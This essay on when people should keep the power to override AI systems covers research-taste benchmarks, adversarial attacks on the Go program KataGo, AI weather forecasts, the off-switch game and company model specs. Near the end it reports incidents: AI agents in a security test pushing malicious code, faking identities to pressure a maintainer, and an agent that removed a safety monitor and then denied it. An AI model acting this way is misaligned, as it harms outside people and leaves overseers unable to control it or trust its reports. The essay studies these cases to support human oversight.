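In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examine whether AI can tell a good research idea from a bad one. They had an AI write proposals for research on AI safety and asked experienced researchers to rate them on a five-point scale. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and one proposal had scored at least two points higher. Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They estimate that another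 researcher would have agreed with the preference 77 percent of the time.

No other model did better. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the models' ranking means little. But being good at other tasks doesn't seem to have made the models good at judging research proposals.

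The test measures agreement with experts, so it can't show who is right. If safety researchers share a mistaken preference, a model that avoids the mistake will lose points. Both sides also had limited resources. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, an online forum, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used very little computation and had no web search. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different questions.

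Epoch's experiment is the most useful of these for someone deciding whether to override an AI. The reviewers who caught the inflated results checked the records of the AI's work, found the repeated runs and discounted them. They didn't need a better idea than the AI's, and anyone else with the same records could confirm what they found. A researcher who feels that an AI's proposal is uninteresting has much weaker grounds for overriding it, since even experts agree with each other only about three times in four on pairs chosen because someone felt strongly about them.

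### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

Some AI systems are far better than people in nearly every situation but fail in one that a person would find easy. The best-studied example is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for positions that KataGo handled badly. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it wasn't otherwise good at Go.

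Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. In Go, a group of stones dies when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo treated the ring as safe and played elsewhere until the ring could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

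A person would almost always be wrong to overrule one of KataGo's moves. In these positions, though, a club player could count the empty points around the ring and see that it was about to be captured. The count has Meehl's four marks, since anyone can repeat it and it shows the danger without any theory of good play.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that fix and two others, which were repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

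The example only partly supports the case for human overseers. People used KataGo for years without noticing the flaw before a computer found it. Such positions rarely arise unless an opponent aims for them. So a person guarding against this kind of failure is most useful where someone has a motive to attack the system, as in fraud detection, and where the person already knows what to look for.

### Weather that breaks records

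Novel situations can arise without an opponent, as in weather forecasting. AI weather models learn from decades of past observations, and several now beat the best conventional forecasts on most standard measures. Conventional models use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Those equations still hold when a town reaches a temperature it has never recorded, but an AI model has to extrapolate from past weather.

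*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, compares several leading AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

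Testing forecasts only on record-breaking days would make any model that predicts records too often look better than it is. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models predicted too few records overall, so the choice of days can't fully explain the results.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI model called FourCastNet after removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from its data. The retrained model couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Its everyday forecasts were as accurate as before, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed this weakness. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of the strongest ones there, apparently because it had learned from storms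 elsewhere.

General AI models also handle some new cases better than others. A case that is new in one place may have occurred in another, and very broad training data will often include something like it. The models are more likely to fail when a case is more extreme than anything in that data.

A human forecaster can't work out next week's temperature by intuition, so replacing the AI's number with a guess would make little sense. But the forecaster can notice that a forecast is close to a record and give more weight to the physics model, which fails in different circumstances. This is still a novelty override, although the better prediction comes from the physics model. Newer AI models may narrow the gap with physics models, especially if their designers build more physics into them.

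### Which novelty overrides survive

Overrides based on a decisive fact that the AI can't see are the most likely to remain useful, because better reasoning doesn't supply the fact. As the AI improves, such facts cause a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose 5 of 1,000 cases turn on a hidden fact and the AI gets all five wrong. If its accuracy on the other cases rises from 90 to 99 percent, its total errors fall from about 104 to about 15, and the share caused by hidden facts rises from one in 21 to a third.

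False alarms also matter more when the AI is more accurate. If people learn of four of the five facts and act on them, they correct four errors. But each false alarm overrides an answer that was almost certainly correct, so four false alarms would cancel the gain. With an AI this accurate, novelty overrides help only while real finds outnumber false alarms.

When people know something a highly capable AI doesn't, that may most often be what they wanted. They can therefore reject a brilliant answer to the wrong question without being cleverer than the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user was asking for. That is one commentator's summary of early reactions, but tests of everyday work also show shortcomings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable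 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees.

Experience that no one has written down is a weaker reason to override a model, and it will probably stop being a reason once someone records it. The nurses in the mining town should still be able to override the model for now, but each time they are right, the hospital gains another case to give the model.

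When a case is new to everyone, a person's guess no longer deserves more trust than the AI's. Novelty is still a good reason to slow down, get a second forecast from a different kind of system, or choose an action that can be undone. A person can also override the AI's prediction based on a check that doesn't depend on the AI, as with the ring of stones or the repeated training runs.

The most direct way for an organisation to check whether people still have these advantages is to record the fact behind each override, give it to the model and ask for a new answer. If the model then does as well as the person over a few hundred cases, people should keep supplying facts but no longer need the final say in such cases. If it still does worse, it is misjudging the facts, and people still have a reason to overrule it.

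They should also recount finds and false alarms whenever the model gains access to new information. Suppose a hospital connects it to pharmacy and ambulance records that contain four of the five decisive facts, so that only one case in 1,000 now depends on a fact the model can't see. If staff still learn of four out of five such facts, they correct 0.8 errors per 1,000 cases, and a single false alarm in those cases cancels the gain.

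Even if people check 1,000 cases and find no decisive fact that the model missed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of finding none. A hospital can learn faster from old cases with known outcomes. It could remove a decisive fact from the model's files, leave it somewhere a careful doctor would look, and measure how often doctors find it and how often they raise false alarms.

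Repaired versions of KataGo passed the old tests but then lost to new attackers, so passing those tests is not enough to show that a flaw like this has been fixed. Stronger evidence would be a long search, by people and programs with full knowledge of the repair and a reward for success, that found no mistake that an ordinary person could see but the AI could not.

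## Whether to keep a human veto over values when AI is highly capable

Once an AI has the facts that led a person to override it, any remaining disagreement may be about values. Suppose a hospital's AI forecasts that an 84-year-old woman with cancer will live about 14 months with chemotherapy and about eight without it. Even if the forecast is exactly right, it doesn't settle which is better for her, and she may refuse treatment because she would rather have eight months at home than 14 in and out of hospital.

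### When the AI predicts values too

A human veto is harder to defend when the AI can also predict what people value. Suppose the woman is unconscious and her son, who has to choose for her, would guess her wishes correctly 75 percent of the time. The AI, using her letters and the choices of thousands of similar patients, would be right 90 percent of the time. If the aim is to do what she would have wanted, a son who rejects the AI's answer on a hunch is overriding it in a routine case, because both are predicting her wishes and the AI is more accurate. He has good grounds to overrule it only if he knows something relevant that the AI wasn't given, such as what she told him last night.

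But prediction can't establish that the doctors should do what she would have wanted, instead of keeping her alive as long as possible. The AI could predict that most people would put her wishes first, but someone would still have to decide that the majority's opinion should be followed. A prediction also doesn't give anyone the right to decide, just as a perfect opinion poll wouldn't make an election unnecessary. If the woman wakes up, the doctors should ask her, even if the AI could predict her answer with 99 percent accuracy.

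OpenAI has a similar rule in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its GPT models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the October 2026 version, under which GPT should point out things a user may have overlooked but should not treat a prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes an example from the document in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. Both ordering it straight away and refusing would break the rule, so GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait before deciding.

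The right to decide doesn't justify every veto. The woman is choosing for herself, but an official who overrules an AI on hospital budgets is choosing for thousands of other people, who are worse off if the official often blocks good decisions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In their game, the designers have programmed a robot to do what is best for a person, but the robot isn't certain what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

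- act at once, bypassing the person;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (7 − 3). If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 7, because the action goes ahead only when it is good.

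A person who errs at rate e blocks that share of the good actions and allows that share of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if the person errs less than 30 percent of the time. If the action is 95 percent likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit on the person's error rate falls to 5 percent. This agrees with the break-even rule, since more than half of the vetoes are right when the error rate is below the limit.

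The limit rises again if a bad action does more harm than a good action does good. In the table, a good action is always worth +10.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of a bad action | Acting alone | With a faultless veto | Veto pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −10 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 95% | −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | −10 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 95% | −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
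| 99% | −100 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9% |

As an AI gets better at knowing what people want, a human veto over its ordinary decisions soon stops being worth keeping. It remains worth keeping much longer for decisions that could do great or permanent damage, even if the person holding it is often wrong.

The calculation assumes both kinds of error are equally common, but an overseer may mostly make one kind. If g is the share of good actions the person blocks and b the share of bad ones the person allows, the veto in the first example improves outcomes when 7g + 3b is less than 3. An overseer who approves everything makes no difference. If the overseer catches half the bad actions, the veto helps only if they block less than about 21 percent of the good ones. That limit falls to 2.6 percent when the action is 95 percent likely to be good.

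Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If the robot's planned action could be either good or bad, the robot does strictly better by waiting for the person to decide, because the decision gives it information about the action. A switch pressed at random, for example by lightning, would give the robot no information, so it would have no reason to leave the switch exposed. The same applies if the person understands too little to judge the action. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

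The paper also covers actions whose value could be any number. If the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit of value, and c is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. So the robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the person's decisions follow the action's real value more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

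The robot bases these calculations on its own estimate of how often its actions are good, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates 95 percent when the true figure is 70 percent, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it bypasses the person. In fact, acting alone is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is underconfident.

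A hospital can check an AI's confidence in its survival forecasts against what happens to patients. It has no comparable record of which decisions were morally right, so it can't easily tell whether an AI that is 95 percent sure about values is right 95 percent of the time. A 5 percent chance of error is therefore a poor reason to remove the human veto if that estimate comes only from the AI.

The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. A modern AI model has many such sources, since its training data include much of what people have written about right and wrong.

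### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. It can follow each order or do something else. The person cares about several features of the result, such as its cost or speed, but the robot has to work out how much each one matters. The person sometimes gives a poor order, but rarely when the mistake would be serious.

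Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the best possible estimate of what a person wants does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. If one order in five is bad, and each bad order leads to a result 10 points worse than the best action, always obeying loses an average of 2 points per order. A new robot could avoid little of that loss, but one that had learned exactly what the person wants could avoid all of it, so requiring obedience gives up more as the robot learns.

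All this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

An AI that books care homes might consider only cost, medical results and distance. If a woman chooses a home for her father that is worse on all three because it will let him keep his dog, no weighting of those features will make her choice best. The AI will therefore treat her order as a mistake and book a different home. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of values in its model could make that order best.

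The researchers also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. Their robot adopts whichever values best explain the orders it has seen. If its model is complete, it should nearly always agree with an order after learning from that order alone. The robot obeyed the first ten orders while it checked whether this was true, and kept obeying if it disagreed too often. It did better than an ordinary learning robot when features were missing, and about as well when none were. Similarly, an organisation whose AI cannot explain many human decisions should suspect a flaw in the AI's model before blaming the people.

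A language model has read about dogs and loneliness, so it is less likely to leave them out. But nobody can list all the considerations that affect its answers, and the model may still give an important one no weight. Milli and colleagues concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience in the meantime.

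### Why a justified dissenter can look like an error

Sometimes nearly everyone overlooks the same consideration. If the ancient Romans had trained an AI on the opinions of 1,000 citizens, 990 of whom accepted slavery, it would have been right 99 percent of the time by predicting that every citizen accepted it. Its designers might have dismissed the ten exceptions as noise, and more data from Rome would only have made the AI more confident. The ten dissenters were right about slavery, but measuring how well the AI predicted Roman opinion could not have shown that.

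In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably guilty of some serious wrong that it doesn't recognise. One of his arguments is that most other societies have had such blind spots, so ours probably does too. He gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet kept slaves and crucified people.

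Williams also argues that our practices could be badly wrong in many ways, so they may well be wrong in at least one, even if each is unlikely. With 15 independent possibilities, each 5 percent likely, the chance that at least one is real is 54 percent. The chance is lower if the possibilities tend to be true or false together.

These arguments assume that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Someone who thinks morality is whatever a society approves of would deny that. The arguments also don't show which of a society's moral views are wrong. Some Romans may have wanted to bring back human sacrifice, and they were dissenters too, so an AI that sided with every minority would do no better than one that sided with the majority.

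Williams recommends treating the search for moral mistakes as urgent and keeping enough resources and flexibility to change course quickly when people find one. A human veto over an AI's goals preserves some of that flexibility, provided people can still bear the consequences of using it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose that ability without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI does more of this, workers and voters have less influence, even if they keep their rights. The paper cites an earlier warning by Critch and Russell that competition could push companies to hand over control gradually, because automated companies act faster and can deal with each other more quickly.

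In the off-switch game, switching the robot off is worth zero. If it were worth −20 because nobody remembered how to do the robot's work, the person would be right to allow an action worth −10. The switch would still work, but using it to stop an ordinary bad decision would do more harm than the decision itself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The problem with the switch doesn't depend on that assumption, because a city that has dismissed its planners would already find it hard to overrule its planning software. To keep a useful veto, an organisation has to keep people who can do the work, or a second system that can.

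### Arguments against the veto

An AI could disagree with the majority about values. An AI in ancient Rome might have noticed, sooner than most Romans, that the reasons for not sacrificing captives were also reasons for not enslaving them. If AI can reason about values, it could contribute to moral progress, and overseers would be foolish to ignore its arguments. But letting an AI act on its moral conclusions is riskier than listening to them. People can check a proof line by line and a forecast against events, but they have no comparable check for a moral argument, and a clever bad one may be hard to tell from a good one. An AI that has found a real moral mistake can explain it and leave the decision to people.

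People may then make the wrong decision, because a veto lets them preserve existing practices, including bad ones. Roman slaveholders with a veto over that AI would have blocked abolition, and the Virginia judges who showed mercy to the young also gave Black defendants harsher sentences.

The harm from a wrong veto depends partly on whether people can reverse it. In the game, an action that the person blocks can never be taken later. If a wrong veto instead only delays a good action, with a loss of 2 rather than 10, the value of waiting at 95 percent confidence becomes 9.5 − 2.4e. The veto is then worth keeping up to an error rate, e, of about 21 percent instead of 5 percent. But a delay that matters little to an official may do irreversible harm to someone else, as it would to a slave who died before abolition. So a veto is easier to defend if the people affected by a decision share the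 veto than if only those who benefit from the status quo hold it.

The AI may also shape the values of the people who are supposed to check it. Overseers who rely on one AI for news, summaries and advice may come to share its views. If they adopt all its mistakes, the veto will not stop any of the bad actions it proposes. Overseers will also use the veto less often, which could look like proof that the AI has learned what people want.

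Some of this influence is acceptable, since people also change their minds because they have heard a good argument. An organisation can preserve some of its overseers' independence by asking them to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and by showing them the best case against its proposal. Neither step will undo years of gradual influence. But this influence is also a reason not to let the AI decide alone, because an AI that can change people's values can make its predictions of those values come true. Its accuracy would then no longer show that it had understood what people originally wanted.

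### When an AI acts against people's wishes

An AI may correctly predict that people would object to an action and then do it anyway. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off some of their safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

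Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that AI agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agents also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. The tests involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu and Gold, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, identify Anthropic's most advanced model as the one behind the fake identities.

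The fake identities suggest, but don't prove, that the agents expected the maintainer to object to their code and were trying to get around the objection. An agent that expected approval would have had no reason to invent people to press for it.

An AI that can predict people's objections can use its predictions either to respect those objections or to evade them. So people might still need a veto over an AI even if it predicts human values better than any overseer.

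The incident can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the institute was testing the agents' hacking skills with some of their safety filters turned off.

Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out such failures, because a company could test a model in many familiar situations and still not know what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

Overall, the evidence supports keeping a human veto over an AI's goals and its most dangerous actions, even if the AI predicts values better than its overseers do. The veto makes sense because nobody can yet verify how far to trust the AI's confidence about values, or whether it will act on the values it can describe. If researchers learn to check both, the case for the veto will depend more on people's right to decide for themselves.

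### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company's models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight. The October 2026 Spec adds an oversight rule that no user or developer can change. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or replace it, or shut it down. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, and it should raise any disagreement through proper channels.

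The Spec's stated reason is that GPT's judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. This addresses the problem of the overconfident robot in the off-switch game, which bypassed a person because its own calculations favored doing so. A GPT model that followed the rule would wait regardless of its calculations.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object, and may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down. The constitution ranks not undermining oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments during the current period of AI development, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. Anthropic expects to give its models more independence as people find better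 ways to establish trust.

The two companies differ more on what values a model should have of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude to care about doing good and also to accept oversight. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

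Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have different weaknesses. If the people in charge give a harmful order that no rule forbids, a model with good values of its own is more likely to refuse. But a model with strong values also has more reason to resist people who try to change those values, so Anthropic depends heavily on Claude putting oversight first. OpenAI's models should have less reason to resist, but OpenAI depends more on having written the right rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

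Neither document guarantees that a model will obey it. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week before the new version came out, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

The Spec also tells GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation. This matters because that appearance can be wrong. Anthropic found four other cases in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

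Under both documents, ordinary users have a veto mainly over their own affairs. OpenAI writes the Spec, and developers and users direct its models within the Spec's limits, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. A user can insist on the chocolate cake but can't change a rule that OpenAI has put at the highest level. If Williams is right that most societies have moral blind spots, AI companies probably have them too, and users who notice one can't correct it by giving the model different instructions. OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the new Spec, but the company decides what to do with the answers.
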